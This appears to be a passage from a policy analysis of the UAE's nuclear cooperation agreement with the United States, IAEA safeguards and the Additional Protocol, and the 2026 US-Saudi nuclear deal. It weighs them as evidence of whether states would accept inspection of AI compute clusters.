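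A Senate subcommittee held its hearing on 7 October, ten days before the review period ended. Its chairman, Robert Casey, praised the enrichment ban but worried that the United States would lose leverage over Dubai's trade with Iran once the agreement was in force. Van Diepen replied that closer relations would make the UAE more cooperative, but conceded that smuggling in the area went back "decades, if not centuries" and would always be hard to stop completely. When Casey asked whether the UAE had taken every necessary step on export controls, Janet Sanderson, another State Department official, said only that the work was still in progress.

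The UAE had been slow to develop its export controls. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a new category of countries that posed a risk of diversion, whose imports of controlled American goods would need extra licences. The proposal named no country, but most people assumed it was aimed at the UAE. The UAE passed its new export-control law that August, but two years later it had not fully staffed the body meant to enforce it, and the seven emirates were still doing that individually.

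The government set up its nuclear institutions much faster. The law containing the enrichment ban followed the white paper by about eighteen months. It also set up a licensing system for nuclear material and created an independent regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation. The government had asked the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and France for comments on the draft. The regulator's first head was William Travers, a former senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

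The difference between the two laws may be the most revealing part of the episode. Congress complained mainly about smuggling, but the UAE's most striking concession was on enrichment. The UAE moved quickly where it had to give up almost nothing, and slowly where compliance would reduce Dubai's trade and annoy Iran. One observer cited by Stein thought the UAE enforced its export rules selectively, doing enough to keep American protection without upsetting Iran.

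That reading is a little harsh. Setting up a regulator for an industry that does not yet exist is easier than setting up a customs regime across seven emirates and their free zones. The UAE had also helped shut down the Khan network, and Al Otaiba listed six interdictions of Iran-bound ships between June and September 2008. In the summer of 2009, the UAE seized a cargo of arms on its way to Iran. Still, its record on export controls is probably the better guide to how it would behave on AI, since inspection of AI clusters would also have real commercial costs.

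### What a signature reveals

The UAE's acceptance of an enrichment ban is strong evidence that it would agree to AI inspections now only if a state that is open to intrusive oversight in general is much more likely to accept such a ban than one that is not. A state with no fuel cycle and an urgent wish for reactors might well accept the ban whether or not it was open to oversight in general. The ban was unique among American agreements at the time, but its rarity alone does not make it strong evidence.

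The Additional Protocol is closer to what AI inspection would involve, but many states have accepted it. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Even India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a protocol in force, according to the Arms Control Association.

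Accepting the Additional Protocol is so common that it can reveal little about whether a state would accept intrusive inspection of a technology it prizes, such as its AI clusters. Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the nuclear record one gives the UAE a 30% chance of being willing to accept such inspection, and that willing states accept the protocol with a probability of 95% and unwilling ones with a probability of 75%. Out of 100 states like this, 28.5 of the 30 willing ones and 52.5 of the 70 unwilling ones would accept the protocol, for a total of 81. Willing states make up about 35% of that total, so learning that the UAE accepted the protocol raises the estimate by only about five percentage points.

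The inputs are debatable because they imply that 81% of states accept the protocol, when 73% actually do. Lowering the figure for unwilling states to 64% fixes that and raises the answer to 39%, which barely changes the conclusion.

Having an Additional Protocol in force sets the UAE apart from most states in its region. *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) lists 24 states in the Middle East, which it defines as the Arab League plus Iran and Israel. Only ten had a protocol in force in September 2025. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Syria, Qatar, Oman, Lebanon and Israel were among those that had not even signed one. Of the six Gulf monarchies, only the UAE, Bahrain and Kuwait had one in force.

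Egypt has firmly refused the protocol, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), but not all of these states have. Oman and Lebanon have so little nuclear material that they may never have considered the matter urgent. Saudi Arabia's position is shifting. Its 2026 agreement with the United States does not include the protocol, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September that Riyadh was preparing to grant the agency "very, very similar" powers over enrichment and other sensitive activities (Murphy, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, 2026).

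If 80% of willing states in the region accept the protocol and 25% of unwilling ones do, which roughly matches the ten out of 24, the UAE's acceptance raises the estimated probability that it was willing from 30% to 58%. That is probably too high, because the United States had made the protocol a condition of nuclear exports to the UAE, so even an unwilling government had a strong reason to accept if it wanted American technology. Most of the neighbours without a protocol never faced that choice.

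| Evidence about the UAE | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the protocol, compared with all states | 95% | 75% | 35% |
| The same, adjusted to the actual share of states | 95% | 64% | 39% |
| Accepted the protocol, compared with its region | 80% | 25% | 58% |
| Accepted the protocol (first row) and complied for 15 years | 82% | 35% | 50% |

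The best reply to this scepticism, reflected in the last row, is that a long record of compliance is stronger evidence than a signature. Iran, for example, signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, applied it provisionally from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. The UAE's protocol, by contrast, has been in force since December 2010.

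Small differences in yearly behaviour add up over many years. Suppose a willing state has a 99% chance of going a year without obstructing inspectors or breaking its word, and an unwilling state has a 95% chance. Over 15 years, their chances of a clean record fall to 86% and 46%. Together with the signature, a clean record would raise the estimated probability that the state is willing from 30% to about 50%.

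This argument is weaker if compliance was never difficult, because the calculation assumes that an unwilling state is tempted to break the rules every year. If the UAE had nothing to hide from nuclear inspectors, it would have complied about as reliably whatever its general attitude to inspection, and its record would add almost nothing to the first row. Years in which the government allowed a burdensome or embarrassing inspection would be much better evidence than uneventful years.

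The inference also becomes weaker over time. Feingold warned that a future regime could walk back the UAE's promise, and recalled that the United States had helped launch Iran's nuclear programme before the revolution there. Senator Ted Kaufman suggested that an Iranian bomb would change attitudes throughout the Gulf. Van Diepen answered that this made it all the more important to "lock countries into the proper path now", which suggests that he did not regard Emirati goodwill as permanent. However, the UAE's leadership has shown more continuity than Feingold feared. Mohamed bin Zayed, who visited Obama as Abu Dhabi's crown prince while Congress was reviewing the agreement, became president of the UAE in 2022, and Al Otaiba is still the ambassador in Washington.

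The motives behind the nuclear agreement are therefore a better guide to AI than the fact that the UAE signed it. Its consent in 2008 and 2009 came under these conditions:

- The UAE gave up nothing that it had built or planned to build.
- It could buy the fuel it needed from several foreign suppliers.
- Washington set its terms before it licensed exports, while the UAE still wanted something from it.
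- The UAE relied on American protection and wanted to be a favoured partner.
- It had a bad reputation in Congress to repair.
- Inspectors would see little that it wanted to keep secret.
- It had a written assurance that no neighbour would get better terms.

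## What may nuclear inspectors do in the UAE?

IAEA inspectors work in the UAE under its comprehensive safeguards agreement and its Additional Protocol. The agency has a model text for each, INFCIRC/153 and INFCIRC/540, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both. The UAE could not negotiate a weaker protocol, because a state with a comprehensive agreement must accept every provision of the model protocol, according to the IAEA's online overview, *Additional Protocol*.

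### Counting declared material

Inspection begins with design information, which the UAE gives the IAEA before any fuel arrives at a new facility. This includes the facility's layout and the route nuclear material will take through it. The agency uses it to choose "strategic points", the places where it can measure or watch the material. If the UAE considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. They may also visit the facility to check that it matches the design.

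The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. It divides its plant into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure everything that enters or leaves. The state reports each month's inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. The operator also takes a physical inventory from time to time, which the state reports too. The difference between the accounts and the physical inventory is called "material unaccounted for".

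Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, and the records with the material itself. They may count items, make their own measurements and test the plant's instruments. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, which they install by agreement with the state. A seal on a reactor or storage cask shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a fuel pool records anything that moves. If both are undisturbed, inspectors do not have to recount everything.

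These rights have fairly tight limits. On a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to the strategic points and see only the agreed records. They normally give a week's notice before visiting a power reactor, but may make some visits unannounced. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff.

The model also caps routine inspection at one sixth of a "man-year" per reactor each year. It defines a man-year as 300 days of access by one inspector, for up to eight hours a day, so the cap is 50 person-days per reactor. For Barakah's four reactors, the maximum is 200 person-days a year, or two-thirds of a man-year.

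If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the strategic points if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can demand urgent action and eventually report the matter to the UN Security Council.

### An example: two missing fuel assemblies

The IAEA's term for the eight kilograms of plutonium that it treats as enough for a bomb is a "significant quantity". At Barakah the plutonium is inside spent fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods more than four metres long. A new assembly for this type of reactor contains about 430 kilograms of uranium. After several years in a reactor, about 1% of the heavy metal in typical fuel is plutonium, which gives:

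430 kg × 1% = 4.3 kg of plutonium per assembly

8 kg ÷ 4.3 kg = 1.9 assemblies

Two assemblies would therefore be enough. This estimate uses typical values, not measurements of Barakah's fuel. If the plutonium share were 0.9%, two assemblies would contain 7.7 kilograms, and a diverter would need a third assembly.

Suppose a fuel pool held 300 spent assemblies at the last inventory, the reactor has since discharged 80 more, and the operator has shipped none away. The books list 380. Counting whole objects leaves no margin of error that could conceal a theft, so if inspectors count 378, they know that two are missing and can identify them by serial number.

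A reprocessing plant is much harder to check because its plutonium is in solution or powder, which inspectors have to measure. At a plant that separated 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The UAE's promise not to build such a plant makes the inspectors' job easier and removes a route to a bomb.

The operator could hide the missing assemblies by putting dummies in their place. Inspectors therefore also test whether the objects in the pool are spent fuel, for instance by looking for the faint blue glow that its radiation produces in water. If two of the 380 objects were dummies and an inspector tested 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one dummy would be 46%. Testing 260 would raise it to 90%.

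Diverting spent fuel would be hard to hide, because the assemblies are so dangerously radioactive that the operator would have to move them with a crane and a heavily shielded cask, in view of the cameras. The government would then need a secret plant to extract the plutonium, and the basic agreement gives inspectors few means of finding one.

### What the Additional Protocol makes the UAE declare

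After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA could make some improvements under its existing powers, such as using satellite images. Other improvements needed new legal authority, so the Board approved the model protocol in May 1997.

Articles 2 and 3 widen what the state must tell the agency, whether or not any nuclear material is involved:

- **Research.** The state describes all research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls. For private work on enrichment or reprocessing, it must make "every reasonable effort" to find out and report.
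- **Buildings.** It describes the use and contents of every building on each nuclear site and provides a map.
- **Manufacturing.** It reports the location and scale of listed activities, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges.
- **Uranium and waste.** It reports on mines, on stocks of uranium that the basic agreement largely ignores, and on certain radioactive waste.
- **Trade.** It reports exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and confirms imports if the agency asks.
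- **Plans.** It sets out its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The UAE's first declaration was due in June 2011, 180 days after the protocol entered into force. The country updates most of it by 15 May each year.

The UAE presumably has little to report under much of this, since its own law bans enrichment and reprocessing. The trade entry is probably the one that covers the country's real weak point. If another state reports that it exported centrifuge parts to Dubai, the IAEA can ask the UAE to confirm that they arrived. Such a check might have exposed some of the Khan network's shipments, but not those whose exporters had misled their own governments about the goods.

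The declarations also have a gap at the weapon-design stage. The protocol defines the relevant research as work on producing, using and processing nuclear material, so it would not cover a team that designed a warhead on computers without handling uranium.

### Complementary access

The protocol calls its short-notice visits "complementary access". The agency must normally give 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. Inspectors already at a nuclear site for another inspection can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. An operator would struggle to dismantle and clean up a hidden laboratory in that time.

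What inspectors may do depends on where they go.

| Place | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a nuclear site | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No alternative |
| Declared mines, uranium stocks and waste stores | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, check records of the material | No alternative |
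| Declared research centres and equipment factories outside nuclear sites | Look around, take samples, use radiation detectors, check production and shipping records | It must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors only if the samples leave the question open | It must try to offer nearby places or other means |

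Environmental sampling is the most powerful of these tools. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth or collect samples of air, water, soil or plants, which laboratories examine for traces of nuclear material. Enrichment and reprocessing tend to leave microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and the mix of isotopes in them can show what took place. Inspectors can therefore learn a lot about a room's nuclear history without learning much else about the room.

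The last row of the table gives the agency its broadest access. The agency could name an Emirati military base or a data centre and ask to take swabs there. It would be entitled to look only for nuclear traces, so a visit to a data centre would reveal nothing about the computing done there.

The protocol limits both where and when inspectors may go, though people sometimes describe it as giving access "anywhere, anytime". Article 4 forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". To visit research centres and factories outside nuclear sites, or places the state has not declared, inspectors need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve, and they must usually let the state explain it before they ask for access. They come during working hours, and Emirati officials may accompany them as long as this does not slow them down. The protocol gives them no general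 right to question staff or search through files.

The Arms Control Association (2026) lists wide-area sampling, which would look for traces across a whole region, among the protocol's tools. Under Article 9, however, the agency may not request it until its Board has approved the technique and the procedures.

The UAE also has some say over which inspectors come. Under the basic agreement, the IAEA needs the state's consent for each inspector. Under the protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, which it can do without giving a reason. If a state's repeated refusals under the basic agreement impeded inspections, the director general could refer the matter to the Board. The UAE must give accepted inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year and let them communicate freely with headquarters, including by satellite.

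### Managed access

Article 7 lets a state ask for "managed access", which restricts what inspectors can see, in order to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons. The state can tell the agency in advance where it expects to ask for this. The two sides then agree on arrangements for the visit.

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a workshop at a nuclear site holds no undeclared uranium, but the workshop contains a supplier's confidential machinery. The operator might cover the machines and lead the inspectors along a fixed route, while letting them swab the floor and use radiation detectors. The inspectors could then check for uranium without seeing the supplier's design.

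Under the article, the host may protect secrets only through arrangements that still allow the agency to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If the covers on the machines prevented that, the operator would have to offer an alternative. The two sides decide during the inspection whether a given arrangement is good enough, and an inspector who disagrees with the host can only report the problem to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

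To protect secrets after inspectors leave, the protocol also requires the IAEA to maintain strict rules on confidential information, including conditions in staff contracts and procedures for suspected leaks. The Board must approve these rules and review them periodically.

### The UAE's record

The UAE concluded its basic agreement in December 2002 and signed the Additional Protocol on 8 April 2009, although a nuclear treaty published by the UK government dates the signing to 9 April.

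The UAE's Additional Protocol gave the IAEA wide powers when it entered into force in December 2010, but for about six more years the country's older Small Quantities Protocol still suspended much of the basic safeguards agreement. The UAE had the original version of the Small Quantities Protocol, from before the agency tightened the standard text in 2005. A state with that version does not have to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, which the IAEA says significantly affects the agency's ability to draw a credible annual conclusion. The suspension ended in February 2017, presumably because reactor fuel was arriving.

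The UAE did not complete the last of its "subsidiary arrangements", which spell out how inspectors apply the basic agreement, until 2021, a year after the first reactor started up. This may have been minor paperwork, but it suggests that the inspection system was not quite finished when the plant began to operate.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state it inspects. For many states it can say only that the material they declared stayed in peaceful use. Its highest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that *all* nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It can therefore reach this conclusion only when both agreements are in force and it has had enough time to build a picture of the whole country.

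Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA’s Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025) reports that the UAE received the broader conclusion for 2024 for the third year running, so the IAEA first drew it for 2022. The article understates the conclusion's scope by describing it as covering "declared" material. Rasheed's *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (2026) reported a fourth broader conclusion in November 2026.

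The broader conclusion sets the UAE apart more than the protocol alone does. The IAEA reported that 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force in 2024 received it. For another 61, the agency could vouch only for declared material. It may simply not have finished evaluating those states, so the lack of a broader conclusion does not mean it suspected them of anything. The UAE received its broader conclusion about twelve years after the protocol entered into force.

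The IAEA can inspect a state less often as it gains confidence in that state. After drawing the broader conclusion for the UAE, it began to apply "integrated safeguards" there, which allow fewer visits because the agency is more confident that no secret plant exists to process stolen fuel.

The IAEA does not appear to have published how many days its inspectors spend at Barakah. The figures in the Emirati press come from the UAE's own regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation. It carried out 36 inspections at Barakah in 2025, totalling almost 1,300 person-days, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). That is more than six times the 200 person-days the basic agreement allows the IAEA for routine inspection of four reactors, though the regulator was also checking safety, security and radiation protection.

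The regulator also reported 48 safeguards-related inspections and 98 inspections of import and export controls. These support the international system because the IAEA starts from the state's own accounts and decides how much to check partly based on their quality. But these are the UAE's inspections of itself, so they should not count as evidence of how readily it accepts outside inspectors.

### The drone strike on Barakah

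On 17 May 2026, during the war with Iran, a drone carrying explosives hit an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter and started a fire. Unit 3 lost its outside power supply and emergency diesel generators took over, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. The UAE blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq, according to the AFP report in Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*.

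Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, visited Barakah on 2 June, just over two weeks after the strike. An IAEA mission later reviewed the response and judged it effective. Both visits concerned nuclear safety, which is separate from checking that nobody has diverted material.

The war does not seem to have stopped that work in the UAE, although the evidence is indirect. In his statement to the Board on 8 June, Grossi described the damage to inspections in Iran at length (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA had halted all field work there in February and had only just resumed it at a single power plant. Grossi mentioned no interruption in the UAE in the published part of the statement, though he would have had good reason to raise one.

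The broader conclusion announced in November covers 2025, so the first finding to cover the war should come in 2027. A state can lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. In June 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, praised Ukraine's cooperation with inspectors but regretted that the agency had again been unable to draw the broader conclusion there.

### How intrusive has inspection been?

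Under the terms the UAE has accepted, foreign inspectors can ask to enter any building at its nuclear site within hours, and they can request samples from places with no declared connection to nuclear power. The government must also tell them about research and plans that involve no nuclear material. Few companies in other industries would accept these terms at their own sites.

The burden of inspections has probably been about as light in practice as Harold McFarlane told the Senate in 2009 it would be, because the UAE has four reactors of a standard type and no fuel-cycle plants.

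The IAEA must have used some of its wider powers, since it could hardly have drawn the broader conclusion without them. But there seems to be no public account of a dispute in the UAE over a visit or over managed access. The UAE may have cooperated well, or inspectors may have had little reason to ask for anything awkward.

Japan is a harder test of the same protocol than the UAE, which has not yet had to open a plant whose technology it badly wanted to keep secret. Inspectors at Japan's enrichment and reprocessing plants have to work close to valuable technology and measure material that they can't count item by item.

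## Has the nuclear bargain held since 2009?

The UAE appears to have kept its nuclear promises. It runs Barakah on imported fuel, and there is no public evidence of an enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory. The IAEA's four broader conclusions support this for 2022 to 2025, and a secret plant from earlier years would probably have left traces that inspectors could find later. The United States appears never to have used its right to reclaim exports or have material removed.

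The UAE has added to its commitments. According to the NUS Middle East Institute, in 2022 it adopted the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member states sell nuclear technology under agreed conditions. The main change since 2009 has been in what other countries have been able to get.

### The ambassador's phone call in 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the major powers that let it enrich uranium under tight limits. That September Ed Royce, the California Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, testified that Ambassador Al Otaiba had telephoned him about the deal and said the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its promise not to enrich. In an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium*, Royce recalled the ambassador saying, "Your worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich,"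 and adding that America's friends would now want it too.

Royce conceded that Al Otaiba had not said the UAE was abandoning the ban, but he took the ambassador to mean that the country had the right to do so and was considering it. The UAE Embassy replied that the government "has not formally changed its views or perspective" on the agreement. The State Department declined to comment. Frank Klotz, who ran the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, told a House subcommittee that he knew of no Emirati request to drop the ban.

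The call probably went roughly as Royce described, although he opposed the Iran deal and the story supported his earlier warning that the deal would spread enrichment across the region. The embassy did not deny the call, and its use of the word "formally" did not rule out an informal remark. Al Otaiba also made the same complaint in public, telling a Carnegie conference that Iran had got a better nuclear deal than the UAE and kept its enrichment programme, according to Daily Alert's summary of an op-ed by Yoel Guzansky.

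On 31 May 2016 the ambassador told an audience at the Brookings Institution, "We are not planning to change our position" (Arms Control Association, *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact*, 2016). He added that the UAE liked its association with the gold standard and had adopted it as a model for others.

The equal-terms clause would not have helped the UAE in 2015, because it applies only to American nuclear cooperation agreements and the Iran deal was not one. The complaint was political, and the UAE seems to have used it to register displeasure rather than to change anything.

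This episode is the closest thing to a test of the Emirati promise. The government had a real grievance and still kept to the agreement, which is more informative than a year in which nothing happened. The test was fairly mild, though, because in 2015 the UAE was building reactors that depended on American permission, and breaking its word would have done it great harm for very little gain.

### Few countries followed the UAE

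Only two of the 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements now in place, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). Both governments depend heavily on American protection, which fits the view that the UAE wanted more from Washington than reactors.

The Obama administration, which had negotiated the Emirati ban, soon stopped asking every partner for one. Vietnam would not accept a ban, and officials decided to judge each country separately. In *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, Nephew (2026), a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, writes that this caused confusion about the criteria. Saudi Arabia in particular could see it as discrimination if the US demanded a ban that others had escaped. He adds that Russia and China were winning reactor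 contracts during this period, though he thinks generous financing explains at least part of their success.

Some neighbours turned to suppliers outside the United States. Jordan, which had resisted the ban, built a training reactor with a South Korean institute, according to the law firm Steptoe. Turkey and Egypt are building power reactors with Russia.

Other American partners have rights that the UAE gave up. Japan has advance consent to reprocess spent fuel. South Korea's agreement lets it enrich uranium to less than 20% if a joint commission approves. Washington opposed Korean enrichment for years, but President Trump dropped the objection in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating what a Korean programme would include. The UAE's equal-terms clause covers only agreements with Middle Eastern countries, so neither case triggers it.

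American demands for the Additional Protocol lasted much better. The Arms Control Association counts only a few agreements that lack it, those with India, Argentina and Brazil, all special cases. India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later negotiated a weaker protocol, while Argentina and Brazil already inspected each other. In a defence act for 2020, Congress required the president to justify in writing any new agreement with a country that had no protocol. Marco Rubio, then a senator, co-wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both the protocol and an enrichment ban. The bill did not pass, and as secretary of state he has since co-signed the memorandum recommending a Saudi agreement that requires neither.

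An American agreement without an enrichment ban is therefore quite normal. Leaving out the Additional Protocol is a much bigger departure.

### What Washington offered Saudi Arabia

The two governments had discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade, and the talks kept stalling over the same two conditions. The Biden administration's version would have required the Additional Protocol, according to The New Republic. The Trump administration told Congress in November 2025 that it would not insist on the Protocol. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the Saudi energy minister, signed two days later. The agreement reached Congress on 24 August, with a separate agreement on inspections and two side letters that remain secret.

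The 30-year agreement does not give Saudi Arabia a right to enrich uranium. When the agreement enters into force, the two governments are to begin a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would make sense. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5%. Enriching up to 20% would require another joint study and further American agreement.

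Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium (90%) takes about 193 units from natural uranium, 56 from uranium already at 5%, and 18 from uranium at 20%. These figures assume the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. About 71% of the work is therefore complete at 5%, and about 90% at 20%. Raising the enrichment ceiling from 5% to 20% would cut the remaining work by two-thirds.

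The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. If it does so for Saudi Arabia, it may use a "black box", meaning an American-built and American-run plant whose workings Saudi staff cannot see. The agreement bars the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes centrifuge designs. But Saudi Arabia could learn something from the study, from its regulator's questions, or from the details it must give the IAEA about the plant. It could also seize the plant if relations broke down.

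The public text does not settle what happens if the study comes out against enrichment, though one of the secret letters may. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could in that case pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years.

### Inspection at covered sites

Instead of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted extra IAEA inspection at "covered sites", where it cooperates with the United States. All enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and related research under the agreement must take place at these sites. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the arrangement before cooperation begins. Much of its wording resembles the protocol the UAE accepted, so the two differ mainly in where they apply.

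| Inspectors' power | UAE, under the Additional Protocol | Saudi Arabia, under the covered-site agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on site | Every nuclear site | Covered sites |
| Information on equipment manufacture | All listed manufacturing in the country | Manufacture related to US cooperation |
| Uranium mines and mills | The state declares them and inspectors may visit | Apparently exempt if Saudi Arabia works without the United States |
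| Checks on an undeclared place | The agency may ask for access to resolve a question | The two governments consult the agency, with no clear duty to open the place |

Suppose Saudi Arabia had an American-built enrichment plant at a covered site and a small secret centrifuge hall 300 kilometres away. Inspectors at the covered site could confirm that nobody was removing uranium. But the secret hall could instead use ore from a Saudi mine, processed at another hidden plant, and centrifuges from a workshop with no link to the partnership. The inspectors would get the same clean result whether or not the hall existed, so that result would not be evidence that there was no hall.

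There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has an undeclared nuclear site. However, the State Department's unclassified proliferation assessment cites press reports of one near al-Uyaynah, on which Riyadh declined to comment. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to visit the location and take samples. Nephew points out that this would also benefit Saudi Arabia, since an impartial visit could dispel a false allegation.

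Inspecting covered sites still has some value. A government planning a secret plant might want to take material, equipment or trained staff from its declared one, and frequent visits make that riskier. The kingdom's comprehensive safeguards agreement also still applies, though it is weak at detecting undeclared work.

Grossi said in September that Saudi Arabia was preparing to grant the IAEA wider powers. A separate agreement with the agency could close part of the gap, even though Washington had stopped demanding those powers.

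A supplier could easily copy the covered-site model for AI. Inspectors with access only to clusters of American chips might learn a good deal about them but nothing about a cluster the host had built elsewhere with Chinese chips.

### The argument over the Saudi terms

The Department of Energy says in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that the two agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". That claim is hard to accept for inspections, since the UAE's inspections are plainly stricter. In May the State Department claimed only that the draft contained every term required by law, according to The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026).

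The administration's better argument is about influence. In its November 2025 report to Congress, quoted by PBS, it blamed earlier "policies of inaction and indecision" for letting competitors get ahead. On this view, a Saudi programme that involves American companies is safer than one that Russia or China builds. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to use "qualified suppliers", mostly American, for reactors and fuel. The administration also says that the extra inspections will cover the most sensitive areas of cooperation, which is true but incomplete.

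Nephew criticised the reported terms in July but was more favourable after he read the text. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026), he notes that the joint study must weigh proliferation risk as well as economics. It also covers conversion, the step that turns uranium into the form centrifuges need. He thinks the supplier terms in effect give Washington a veto over Saudi nuclear projects, and that a verified 5% limit would keep the kingdom a reasonable distance from weapons material. He still worries about cheating and precedent.

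Critics of the Saudi agreement first cite what Saudi leaders have said. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible". Senator Edward Markey, who opposed the UAE's agreement as a House member in 2009, calls the Saudi one "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East". The proliferation assessment acknowledges that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls, a complaint Congress also made about the UAE.

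The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would have supplied enrichment technology instead. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines since 2011 have called for an Additional Protocol, or an equivalent regional arrangement, before such a sale. Neither has sold enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, and Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors. But the guidelines aren't binding, and they will be harder to defend if the United States ignores them. Nephew asks how Washington would react if China built an enrichment plant in Cuba under Chinese safeguards alone.

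The defenders have a fair case on enrichment, because Washington has not yet approved any and can still refuse, at least for uranium covered by the agreement. Their case on inspection is much weaker. Just Security had earlier suggested a bilateral arrangement that would let the IAEA investigate undeclared activity while easing Saudi fears about visits to sensitive government or cultural sites. The final agreement adopted a bilateral arrangement but apparently left out the power to investigate. An AI inspection deal could leave out the same power, because a host will probably object most strongly to visits outside the places it has chosen to show.

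### Where the agreement stands

Congress has 90 days of session to block the Saudi agreement, as it did for the UAE's. House Democrats had introduced a resolution of disapproval by 17 September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Markey and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a Senate version on 15 October. Some Republicans also have doubts. John Barrasso of Wyoming warned that the agreement could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment.

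On 1 December, Markey and Merkley said they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next on blocking the Saudi nuclear agreement. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters report, considers the measure unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. If it did pass, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expects the agreement to enter into force later that month.

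Congress could still delay or block the agreement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and the two senators have promised to keep trying to stop it or attach restrictions. Congress has done something similar before, when it made exports to China conditional on a certificate of good conduct.

The other obstacle is President Trump. On 23 July, a day after announcing the agreement, he wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE and Bahrain recognised Israel. He also wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material", although the text his energy secretary had just signed describes a path to it. The administration repeated the demand about Israel when it sent the agreement to Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026).

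The agreement does not mention the accords, so it can enter into force without them. The administration could presumably still enforce the demand by withholding export licences or its consent to later steps. Saudi officials have avoided arguing about the demand in public, and the kingdom has long said that recognition of Israel must follow progress towards a Palestinian state.

### What the UAE may ask for

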